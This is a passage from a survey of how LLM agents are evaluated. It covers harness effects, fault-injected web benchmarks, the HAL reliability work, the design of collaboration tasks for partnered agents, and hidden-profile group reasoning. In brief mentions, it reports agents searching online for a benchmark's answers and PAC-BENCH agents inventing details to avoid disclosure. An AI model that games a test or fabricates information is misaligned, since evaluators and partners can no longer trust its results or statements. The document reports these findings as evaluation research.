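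*Failed runs.* Liu and Han include attempts that hit a limit, which usually count as failures, but exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults. This is sensible, though it can inflate the score of a harness that crashes often. Suppose an agent completes 170 of 300 tasks and 20 attempts crash. Its success rate is 56.7% if the crashes count as failures and 60.7% if they are excluded, and readers need both figures. Some crashes are hard to classify as agent failures or infrastructure faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) lost 13 attempts because two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.

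*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, plus the cost of human review, divided by the number of successes. By that measure, each success on WebArena-Pro cost $0.89 with Codex, $2.06 with Claude Code and about $10.50 with GenericAgent and Claude Opus 4.7.

The harness can affect token use more consistently than it affects success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. Liu and Han found differences ranging from under 10% to three- or fourfold, depending on the model. A harness that uses few tokens with one model may therefore use many with another.

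### Adding faults to a web benchmark

Copied websites usually run on a stable network with servers that always respond. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds network and server errors to existing benchmarks. It passes all traffic between the agent and the website through a program that can delay a page or replace it with an error, so neither the agent nor the benchmark needs changing. A simulated network error is a ten-second delay followed by an error page, and a simulated server error is a page with the code 500. Kara and colleagues expected a good agent to reload the page, as a person would.

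These are the success rates with GPT-4o. REAL is a set of 112 tasks on replicas of popular sites.

| Benchmark | No fault (%) | Server error (%) | Network error (%) | Network error, told to reload (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| WebVoyager | 42 | 30 | 2 | 41 |

Network errors removed at least 70% of the successes on every benchmark. On WebArena, the average episode shrank from 12.6 steps to about 3, because the agent declared the task impossible and stopped. Much of the drop therefore comes from the agent giving up too early, which instructions can sometimes fix. Telling the agent to reload recovered nearly all of the loss on WebVoyager and part of it on WebArena, but on REAL the score fell by one task. Each benchmark used a different agent, so the table can't show which kind of site is most fragile.

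Training may also help. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on episodes in which an agent recovered from a fault, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% relative to the untrained model. The main results are still for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that did poorly even without faults, so we can infer little from them about how much performance a current agent would lose.

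### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Online-Mind2Web leaderboard kept at Princeton is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents on nine benchmarks and lists cost next to accuracy. For its 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 episodes, which cost about $40,000. The records showed problems that the scores did not, such as agents searching online for a benchmark's answers or booking flights with the wrong credit card.

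The team behind Princeton University's *HAL* now works on measuring reliability instead of adding new models, according to the project's page. The main result so far is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on a general assistant test and on 26 customer service tasks. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and safety. Accuracy rose much more than reliability over two years of releases.

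They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, while four successes score only 0.36. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Most models coped well when a fifth of tool calls failed, but many did worse when the instructions were only reworded. GPT-4o coped less well with failures in WAREX, though a missing web page may be harder to recover from than a failed tool call.

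HAL's data also show how far a ranking depends on the harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models, with 1 as perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers, but 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577) because HAL used only two harnesses on that benchmark. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, were reliable on all nine benchmarks, at 0.935 or higher.

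On the leaderboard, GPT-5 scored almost 6 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with SeeAct, but 8 points lower with the Browser-Use harness. Each entry is a single run. By the interval formula, the ten-point gap between GPT-5's two scores is a clear difference, but the three-point gap between Claude's is not.

The costs are less certain than the scores. According to a notice of 5 October 2026 on the *Online Mind2Web* page, some costs and token counts were too high because the software had counted some responses twice. This exactly doubled the figures for the affected models and left the others unchanged. The team had not yet recalculated the doubled figures. The listed costs also ignore providers' discounts for cached text.

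The error can't account for large differences in cost. GPT-5 cost $736 with Browser-Use and $171 with SeeAct, so Browser-Use was at least twice as expensive even if the error doubled only its figure. But the listed prices are too close to tell whether GPT-5 with SeeAct really cost more than the cheaper o4-mini entry, listed at $162. The error may also affect Hardy and colleagues' estimate that all nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000 to run, because they used the leaderboard's prices. HAL publishes the full record of every model call, so others can recount the tokens.

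## Designing a task for equal partners

Most of the tasks described so far would make poor team tasks, because one capable agent can finish them alone. If two agents share a shopping task and one does all the clicking, the success rate mostly measures that agent's ability. A designer who wants to test collaboration has to make the partners depend on each other, and then check that they do.

### Three conditions

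Suppose agents A and B have to arrange a meeting. A is free in slots 1, 3 and 5, and B is free in slots 3, 4 and 6, so only slot 3 suits both. Neither can see the other's calendar. This task tests collaboration between equals only if it meets three conditions.

*No partner can reliably succeed alone.* A can't see when B is free, but it can pick one of its own three free slots and be right one time in three. If the checker accepts any booking in slot 3, a pair that exchanges no messages scores 33%, so a team that scores 40% has gained little from talking. Extra attempts make guessing easier, and with three different guesses A always succeeds. The designer can lower the chance score by allowing one attempt, adding more free slots, or having each agent name a slot separately, since two agents guessing independently both name slot 3 only one time in nine. A guess can nearly always still succeed,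 so the evaluator should run an agent that guesses and report its score next to the team's.

*The partners' combined information is enough.* Anyone who sees both calendars can find slot 3. If slot 3 fell on a holiday that neither calendar showed, the agents could communicate perfectly and still fail. A designer can check this by giving one agent all the information, as *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) did. In its puzzle, one agent knows the position and shape of each piece, and the other knows the shape and colour. Most models solved the puzzle alone with full information, so when a pair of those models failed, the likely cause was communication.

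*Neither partner can decide alone.* Splitting the calendars between A and B doesn't guarantee them an equal say. If A can book the meeting by itself, A is in charge and B only supplies information. They have an equal say if the booking takes effect only when both confirm it.

A task can meet all three conditions and still need very little conversation. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes this with levels of interactivity. A game is level 0 if the player who answers can reach a target score without help, level 1 if one message of limited length from the partner is enough, and so on. Choosing the meeting slot is level 1, since B can send "3, 4, 6". If a message could hold only one number, the agents would need several messages. Eisenstein and colleagues look for games that need at least two messages, so they use images and tables, which are hard to describe in a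 few words.

Another check is to switch communication off. If the team does equally well without it, the task doesn't require communication. In *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, switching it off lowered every model's performance, and by much more on sequential tasks.

### Designs from the study of conversation

Researchers who study human conversation faced the same problem decades earlier. They wanted people to speak freely, but about something the researcher controlled. One solution was the Map Task, which *The HCRC map task corpus* (1991) traces to work published in 1983. Two people sit opposite each other, each with a map the other cannot see. The Instruction Giver's map shows a route, and the Instruction Follower has to draw it on a map without one. Some landmarks differ between the maps. HCRC, the research centre behind the collection, recorded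 128 of these dialogues with 64 students. Its main measure of success is the number of one-centimetre grid squares between the original route and the drawn one, so small errors count less than large ones.

In maze games, players also had to agree on language. *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (Garrod and Anderson, 1987) analysed 56 dialogues from a computer maze game in which players had to describe positions to each other, and different pairs developed different schemes. The split mazes that Davidson and colleagues gave to language models create a similar need, because two agents who number the rows differently can agree on a move but mean different squares.

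MutualFriends comes closest to a test of equals. In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) gave each player in a pair a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school and employer. Exactly one friend appeared on both lists, and the pair succeeded only if both players selected that friend within five minutes. About 81% of 11,157 conversations succeeded, and most of the rest failed because someone left early. To discourage guessing, the software allowed only one selection every ten seconds, but a player could still work through a list of twelve in two minutes.

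Eisenstein and colleagues built a version for language models, with 9 to 25 people on each list. The models scored higher when they were allowed more turns, but so did a program that proposed a random person on each turn, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the models were using the conversation. With 16 turns, this program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. Many of the models apparently did much the same as the program, naming one person after another until they found a match.

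### The designer's choices

AsymPuzl gives each agent half of the information, and the halves fit together exactly, so the agents only have to share what they know. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle, usually by sending everything within two turns. GPT-4o solved 80% of the five-piece puzzles but only 17% of the twenty-piece ones. A harder design uses information that is difficult to describe. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' games, an agent describes a photograph and its partner picks it out from six, so the describer has to guess which details will distinguish it from the others. The designer can also split abilities. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues) gives partners different knowledge and skills in a tabletop logic puzzle. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides both information and the authority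 to act among three agents.

A task designer can tell the partners that they have different information or leave them to notice it. HCRC told its speakers that their maps differed but left them to discover how. Agents that know about the difference have to ask the right questions, but those that don't must first notice that something their partner said doesn't fit, which is a separate ability. The evaluator should therefore publish the exact instructions.

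A task can let agents write whatever they like or restrict them to a fixed message format. A fixed format can leave out the fact that matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each know the type of one connector and must decide whether the two match. If they may exchange only probabilities, both send 50% and learn nothing, whereas exchanging the connector types would give them the answer. Free messages can fail too, because the agents have to choose what to send. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), agents that could write freely almost never solved mazes whose map was split between them, although one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Exchanging probabilities worked better. Free messages test whether an agent can select what to send, while a fixed format mostly tests whether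 it can use what it receives.

Giving partners more turns lets them correct each other, but it usually also lets them say more. Eisenstein and colleagues separated the two effects by giving each player 128 tokens, divided into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With more turns, scores stayed flat in most games and fell in the image games, largely because the models stopped early. Even with 16 turns available, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average in the photograph game. More turns shouldn't have lowered scores, since the players could have spread the two-turn conversation over them. People had done a similar task with 86–91% success, but the comparison is rough because they chose among more photographs, spoke aloud and had no word limit.

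When Cadet and colleagues gave each agent feedback on which of its own pieces were wrong, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 43% to 63%. When they also reported the partner's wrong pieces, Claude 3.5's success rate fell from 87% to 37%. The agents couldn't see their partner's puzzle, so the extra information may have confused them.

Tasks differ in who may act. In the Map Task only the Follower draws, and in AsymPuzl each agent edits its own copy. Of the three, only MutualFriends forces a joint decision, because both players have to select the answer.

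### From COMMA to GPTNT

*Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes* is a 2015 video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other holds the manual for defusing it. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into ten kinds of visual puzzle without the time pressure. A Solver sees the puzzle and acts, while an Expert reads the manual and gives advice. The pair may take ten turns and make three mistakes. Ossowski and colleagues changed most of the manuals so that models could not rely on having read the originals.

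In COMMA, the score an agent can get by chance varies widely between puzzles. An agent that chose random actions scored 57% on the wire-cutting puzzle and zero on the password puzzle, and it averaged 18.7% overall with partial credit. Two reasoning models averaged less, at 16.8% and 15.0%. One of them, R1-OneVision, scored 45% on wire-cutting, which would look like moderate success without the random agent's 57% for comparison.

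A pair of GPT-4o agents averaged 41.7%. When a person replaced the Solver and GPT-4o remained the Expert, the average rose to 69.0%, so the Expert was giving usable advice that the GPT-4o Solver often failed to act on. But the human players were the researchers who had designed the puzzles, so other people would probably score lower.

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original game and its clock. A bomb has up to eleven puzzle modules, such as a set of wires or a keypad of odd symbols. The Defuser can turn the bomb, zoom in, press buttons and cut wires, but sees only one side at a time. The Expert has the manual and can only send messages or wait. A module's solution often depends on something elsewhere on the bomb. For example, the Expert may need to know whether the last digit of the serial number is odd, and the Defuser then has to find the number on another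 side. The game ends after a third mistake or when time runs out.

In the main test, both agents can act at once and the clock keeps running while the models write, so long messages and reasoning use up game time. In early trials, models often used more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, which took about a minute, or a fifth to a third of the time available. Parekh and colleagues effectively turned extended reasoning off and limited each response to 1,000 tokens.

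They tested five models, each paired with a copy of itself, on ten bombs with three or four modules, taken from levels 2 and 3 of the game's seven difficulty levels. No pair defused a bomb. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, solving 5 of the 34 modules, and the five pairs solved 15 in total. Stopping the clock while the models wrote helped only a little, with two of the fifty attempts succeeding.

Ten pairs of people played the same bombs in real time. On average, each pair defused 2.8 of the ten bombs and solved 20.8 modules. The best pair defused six bombs, and the worst defused none but solved 18 modules, more than all the models combined. Nine of the twenty people had never played before. Time was also a problem for the human pairs, causing 74% of their failures.

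The comparison is not entirely fair. The people talked aloud, could interrupt each other and could discuss one game before starting the next. The models had a perfect record of the conversation and the whole manual in view. Parekh and colleagues used mid-sized versions of the commercial models, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or models given time to reason. Still, the gap is so wide that speech alone probably doesn't explain it.

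The most informative results come from simpler bombs with one module each. Every model attempted 110 of them in each of these set-ups:

| Model | Two copies, clock running (%) | Two copies, clock paused (%) | One agent with the manual, clock paused (%) | One agent without the manual, clock paused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 | 38.2 | 34.5 | 23.6 |
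| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Average | 9.5 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 16.9 |

The last column is a problem for the first design condition. An agent with neither a partner nor the manual should have to guess, and random play succeeded 2.7% of the time. But the models averaged 16.9%, evidently because they remembered parts of the manual, which has been online for about a decade. GPT-5.2 solved all ten bombs with the basic wire module this way. Parekh and colleagues suggest randomising the rules in future, which would remove most of the advantage of remembering the manual.

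The table also shows that GPTNT measures much more than collaboration. One agent with both the bomb and the manual did hardly better on average than two copies that had to talk, so most of the models' failures on these bombs would have happened without a partner. Parekh and colleagues find a larger drop in performance from working together, but they compare the solo score with an average over all partners, including weaker models. Communication most clearly held back Qwen, which solved more than twice as many bombs alone.

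### Can partners with different jobs be equals?

The Defuser and the Expert can reasonably be called partners, since they need each other and neither can give the other orders, but they don't have equal authority. Only the Defuser can act, and the Expert can't stop the Defuser from ignoring advice and cutting a wire.

The results also suggest that the Defuser matters more than the Expert. Parekh and colleagues tried all 25 pairings of their models on the single-module bombs with the clock paused. Average success ranged from 8.9% to 31.5% depending on the Defuser, and from 15.5% to 28.0% depending on the Expert. With InternVL as Defuser, success never exceeded 12.7%, whichever model was the Expert. The Defuser's authority is probably only part of the reason, because the Defuser also has to read the images and find its way around the bomb.

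Players can have different jobs without this imbalance. The pair would be equal if the rules let the Defuser cut a wire only after the Expert had confirmed the instruction. The Defuser would still see the bomb and the Expert would still read the manual, but each would have a veto. Every action would require an extra message, which matters when the game is timed. Swapping jobs halfway, as the human pairs did, gives both players the same opportunities over ten games but leaves each game unequal.

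The alternative is to assign no jobs. In the task behind *Meet Up! A Corpus of Joint Activity* (2019), two people try to find each other in an unfamiliar environment. Neither gives instructions, and they have to agree on whether they have met. This task suits a study of how equals divide the work, because the rules leave that to them. A task with fixed jobs is better for testing whether a specialist can explain what it knows to a partner who can't see that information.

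### Cooperating without revealing everything

Sending the partner everything makes sense in most of these tasks, but it fails if some information is private. In one COMMA puzzle, the Solver uses a cash machine with the Expert's help and must not reveal the PIN. GPT-4o and Gemini had the highest success rates of the models on this puzzle but also revealed the PIN most often. The human players succeeded every time without revealing any private information.

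*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns the problem into a benchmark of 100 scenarios. Each has two agents that work for different owners, such as a software company and a supplier of AI services. The agents share a goal, for instance a joint schedule, but each has its own memory and a rule about what it must not disclose. Park and colleagues used a language model to remove scenarios that needed no real interaction and those that the privacy rules made impossible. These filters closely match the first two design conditions.

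In the scheduling example, suppose A may not share its calendar. It can no longer send "1, 3, 5", but it can propose slot 3. If B accepts, each learns only that the other is free then. If A proposes slot 1 first, B's refusal reveals that B is busy then. The agents have to reveal something, so the task tests whether they reveal more than the decision requires.

PAC-BENCH scores the task and privacy separately, then counts the episodes that satisfied both. Two copies of GPT-5.1 completed the task in 76% of scenarios, kept their secrets in 73% and did both in 56%. Two copies of Llama 3.3 kept their secrets in 66% but did both in only 6%. A privacy score alone would not show this difference, since an agent can protect its secrets by saying nothing useful. A judge model decided whether the agents had met each requirement, so its errors would affect these figures.

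Park and colleagues conclude that privacy rules substantially impair collaboration. This holds for the stronger models, whose completion rate fell by about ten points compared with free sharing. When Llama or Qwen started the conversation, partial credit fell but the share of fully completed tasks rose, by 1.5 and 7 points respectively. The agents also failed in ways that free sharing would not cause. About three quarters of the worst disclosures came within an agent's first three messages. Some agents were so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification, and others invented details to avoid giving the real ones. These inventions caused 41% of the task failures in the sample that Park and colleagues examined.

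The distribution of secrets also affected how often the agents asked questions. When only one agent had a secret, 58% of its messages contained a question, while its partner asked none. When both had secrets, each asked questions in about half of its messages. A designer who wants both partners to seek information should therefore give each of them a secret.

As in the split mazes, the agents had unequal influence even though they followed the same rules. The rate of full success, averaged over partners, ranged from 18.5% to 54.3% depending on which model started the conversation. When averaged over starters, it ranged from about 26% to 44% depending on the partner. GPT-5.1 and Qwen succeeded together in 54% of scenarios when GPT started and 30% when Qwen did, but GPT and Claude reached 47% in either order. Telling the second agent to take the lead did not remove the imbalance. An evaluator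 should therefore run every mixed pair in both orders and report the two scores separately, because an average would not show how much the result depends on who speaks first.

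## Comparing a team with one agent

A team's score is hard to interpret without a single agent's score on the same task. If two agents solve half of their mazes, they may have failed the rest because they communicated badly or because neither is good at mazes. In GPTNT, most of the pairs' failures on the simpler bombs had little to do with teamwork.

The most informative comparison tests the same model in three conditions. One agent gets all the information in one piece, such as a complete map. One agent gets the same information in separate parts, such as two maps that each show half of the maze. Finally, two partners get one of those parts each. The evaluator can then calculate two costs:

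cost of joining information = score with the complete map − score with both partial maps

cost of working together = score with both partial maps − team score

Suppose a model scores 0.95 with the complete map, 0.85 with both partial maps and 0.55 as a team. The score drops by 0.10 when the model has to join the maps, and by another 0.30, the collaboration gap, when it has to work as a team. An evaluator who tested only the complete map and the team would attribute the whole 0.40 loss to teamwork, although a quarter of it occurs without a partner.

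### Two agents and one maze

Davidson and colleagues made this comparison with 32 models. Their mazes are grids of 6 by 6 cells, with 30% of cells as walls, and the average solution takes seven to nine steps. In a team, each partner gets a half-hidden copy of the maze, and the two copies together show every cell. The prompt tells each agent that some cells are hidden and that it must share information with its partner. The agents can write whatever they like for up to 50 turns. They agree on moves one step at a time, and the game ends if they walk into a wall. Each model made 100 attempts alone and 100 teamed with a copy of itself.

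Some pairs write "down" and others write "(2,1)", so a simple program can't read the route from the conversation. GPT-4.1 extracted the agreed moves from each transcript. A program then tried many possible coordinate systems and kept the interpretation most favourable to the agents. The score is:

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. If the shortest path has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. A pair that never leaves the start scores 0, and a pair that wanders to a cell ten steps from the goal scores −0.25.

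With the complete map, about half of the models were nearly perfect. Splitting the map in two clearly lowered the score of about a third of them, even though a single agent still had both halves. Almost all the models then did worse with a copy of themselves than they did alone. These are some of the results for pairs of copies:

| Model | Average score with a copy | Mazes solved with a copy (%) |
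|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82 |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23 |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4 |

The average score gives generous partial credit. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini got about two fifths of the way on average but solved only one maze in a hundred, although the model can solve these mazes alone. The average score and the share of mazes solved also rank o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite orders.

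Distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones, did particularly badly in pairs. GPT-5 nano scored 0.38 when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5. Size alone does not explain this, because Grok 3 mini, which is reportedly not distilled, did far better than the larger Grok 3.

GPT-5, the strongest of the 2025 models, had almost no gap on this task, although the gap was very common among those models and Davidson and colleagues call it fundamental. GPT-5 solved mazes of up to 12 by 12 cells perfectly alone and did only slightly worse when it worked with a copy of itself on mazes of 8 by 8 and 10 by 10. Its few recorded failures on the small mazes were scoring errors, because the scoring program did not recognise cell names such as "r1c2".

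Conversation length and the turn limit are unlikely to explain the gap, since most conversations ended within 20 to 40 short messages and failed pairs rarely ran out of turns. Grading errors are also an unlikely cause, although grading was less reliable for teams. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-marked a sample, at least one grader disagreed on 29% of team successes, compared with 9% of solo successes. But a majority vote of the three graders changed the average team score by only 0.01.

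The comparison still favours the single agent a little, because it can review its whole route once before submitting it, whereas a pair's moves take effect as soon as both agree. It is unclear how much this matters, since a partner can also catch a mistake before a move. For Claude Sonnet 4, the measured gap is certainly too large, because its copies sometimes split up and explored separately, which the rules did not forbid but the scoring program counted as failure.

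### Agreeing on what (1,2) means

One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how a pair can fail even when both agents try to cooperate. The first agent listed its walls and open cells as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in both systems, so nothing obvious revealed the difference.

The first agent proposed moving right to (1,2), which was open. Its partner used (1,2) to mean the cell below the start, which was a wall, so it objected that (1,2) was a wall. The first agent reasoned that a wall on either map must be impassable, apologised for its correct suggestion, and agreed to move down into the wall instead. A cell that is open on one copy of a maze can't be a wall on the other, so the contradiction should have prompted the agents to check whether they meant the same cell.

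Partners avoid such mistakes through grounding, in which they make sure they mean the same thing by their words. o3 typically opens by numbering the rows and columns, writing out its map, giving the start and goal positions, asking about missing cells and proposing a first move. GPT-4.1 mini's opening message explained the symbols but proposed no coordinate system.

Davidson and colleagues had language models mark signs of grounding in conversations from 53 pairings, such as whether the agents agreed on the start and goal or merged their maps. Pairings with more grounding scored higher (r = 0.69). Conversations averaged 0.75 when the agents planned more than three moves ahead and 0.47 when they went step by step. Planning ahead requires at least one agent to know both maps, so grounding may help partly by making plans possible. These are correlations, and the analysis controls for the models'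 strength using only three broad groups.

### Mixed pairs and the first message

The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini solved 52% of the mazes when o3 spoke first and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. Its average scores in those two orders were 0.77 and 0.62, between the 0.39 of two GPT-4.1 minis and the 0.88 of two o3s. The order mattered more when GPT-4.1 mini worked with Grok 3 mini. That pair scored 0.74 when Grok 3 mini spoke first and 0.42 when GPT-4.1 mini did, although these scores come from fewer conversations and have wide margins of error.

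A mixed pair usually scores no higher than two copies of its stronger model, even though the stronger model can veto its partner's bad moves. It can also score lower than two copies of its weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which started, and each did better with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4, however, scored 0.86 as the second speaker with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76 and two copies of Claude scored 0.48. The evidence that the mixed pair beat the two copies of Gemini is modest, since the margins of error just touch.

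A model that works well with a copy of itself doesn't always work well with a different model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when each was paired with a copy of itself. But when Flash-Lite was the second speaker, the pair scored 0.71 with Flash and only 0.54 with Pro. Apparently, Flash-Lite could not follow Pro's short messages, although another Pro could.

Partners also need to challenge each other. In one exchange, Grok 3 mini proposed a legal move that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected. Grok went back over the map with Gemini and asked again, and Gemini recognised its mistake. In another, Gemini misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1, which went along with the error. About half of the conversations that the models marked contained at least one disagreement. Copies of the same model disagreed less often than different models did, which is not necessarily an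 advantage if both copies have made the same mistake.

Davidson and colleagues provide the best evidence that the opening matters, using a method they call relay inference. They let o3 start a conversation with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker model after two, four, six or eight turns. A single message from o3 raised the final score substantially. That message mainly gave o3's partner a clear way to describe cells, which the two weaker agents kept using. It could not have supplied the whole route, because o3 had seen only its own half of the maze.

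In the reverse experiment, two weak agents started and o3 replaced one of them later. The later o3 joined, the less it helped, probably because it tends to imitate the style of a conversation it joins. If only part of a conversation can use an expensive model, that part should be the beginning. The relay result also makes it more plausible that grounding improves scores, since the experiment changed the opening and left the rest to the same weak model.

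### When the shared facts point the wrong way

The maze agents know from the start that their partner has something they need, which members of a real team often don't know. Social psychologists study this situation with a "hidden profile", a decision in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts that only one person knows reveal the right one.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the method into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four community leaders have to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy and that there has been a mudslide on its walking trails, so it looks like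 the worst choice.

Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts mean that the bridge will flood, and the other two mean that the tunnel is blocked, so the only way out is the driveway to North Hill. None of the four facts is decisive alone, so the group has to combine them.

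HiddenBench has 65 such tasks, and Li and colleagues ran 15 models on each task ten times. The agents voted, discussed the decision and voted again. After discussion, 30.1% of the votes were right, while single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Random guessing on a task with three options would be right a third of the time, so the teams did no better than guessing. Their score was low both because the shared facts were strongly misleading and because discussion did little to correct the agents' mistakes.

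Models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, at 75 points, and discussion made practically no difference for GPT-5 nano. The GPT-5 family ranked near the bottom here, although GPT-5 did very well in the maze study. The reasoning setting may partly explain this. The tasks also differ, because HiddenBench agents have to realise that they need to ask, which the maze agents already know.

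People find hidden profiles difficult too. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises 65 studies in which human groups discussed shared facts much more than unique ones and solved far fewer hidden profiles than fully informed groups. Li and colleagues gave three of their tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers:

| Correct votes | People (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
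|---|---|---|
| Facts split, before discussion | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Facts split, after discussion | 38.5 | 23.3 |
| All facts from the start | 60.4 | 73.3 |

Through discussion, people gained 26 of the 48 points they could have gained by having all the facts, or about 54%. GPT-4.1 gained 22.5 of a possible 72.5 points, or about 31%. The model was better than people at using the full set of facts but worse at getting them from its partners. The human percentages are rough because they come from only 24 groups and three tasks, and people's advantage may not hold against a better model.

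### Is discussion really the problem?

HiddenBench compares a team with a fully informed agent, but it has no single agent that receives the facts in separate parts. Some of the 50-point difference could therefore come from the difficulty of combining facts. To test this, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message, so the agents only had to combine them. They also tried adding an agent that summarised each round, and a structured discussion in which each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and voted.

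| Discussion, on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Free, with a summary every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| All facts disclosed in the first round | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once the facts were in the conversation, both models nearly always found the answer. Combining the facts was evidently easy, and most of the loss came from failing to share them. The size of the improvement is less certain because these 18 tasks appear to be unusually hard for free discussion, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% on this sample.

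According to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, HiddenBench and the earlier studies of human groups established that groups fail to pool information and that structured disclosure helps. The evidence for structured disclosure is strong, but the claim about pooling needs qualifying because the HiddenBench agents did not know that their facts differed. They also had instructions to keep each message to one or two sentences, which left little room for facts that might turn out to matter.

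On the three tasks used with people, telling the GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%. Not knowing that their information differed therefore explains some of the team's gap, but more than half of the gap remained even when the agents were told to share everything. *BASIS* (2026) proposes a milder prompt for the same 65 tasks, which asks each agent to consider what the others may know or lack. The facts and the discussion schedule stay the same, so any difference in score would come from the prompt.

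The selection of tasks also affects the main results. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only its own share. They added three tasks of their own and five from studies of people. The filter guarantees a high solo score and a low starting score for GPT-4.1, and probably pushes the scores of similar models the same way. It did not use the votes after discussion, so it did not directly select tasks on which discussion fails. The selection did not use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still lost 31 points. The average gap of about 50 points was measured on tasks chosen to mislead, so we shouldn't expect the same loss in ordinary teamwork.

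Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But each additional member brought another fact that the group needed, so larger groups also had harder problems. Most group sizes had only five to seven tasks.

Making one agent a critic helped some models and hurt others. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the rest, the score rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same change lowered the score from 88.9% to 30.6%. Evaluators who want to know whether dissent helps should test it with the models that will be used, since one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

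### Steering the discussion

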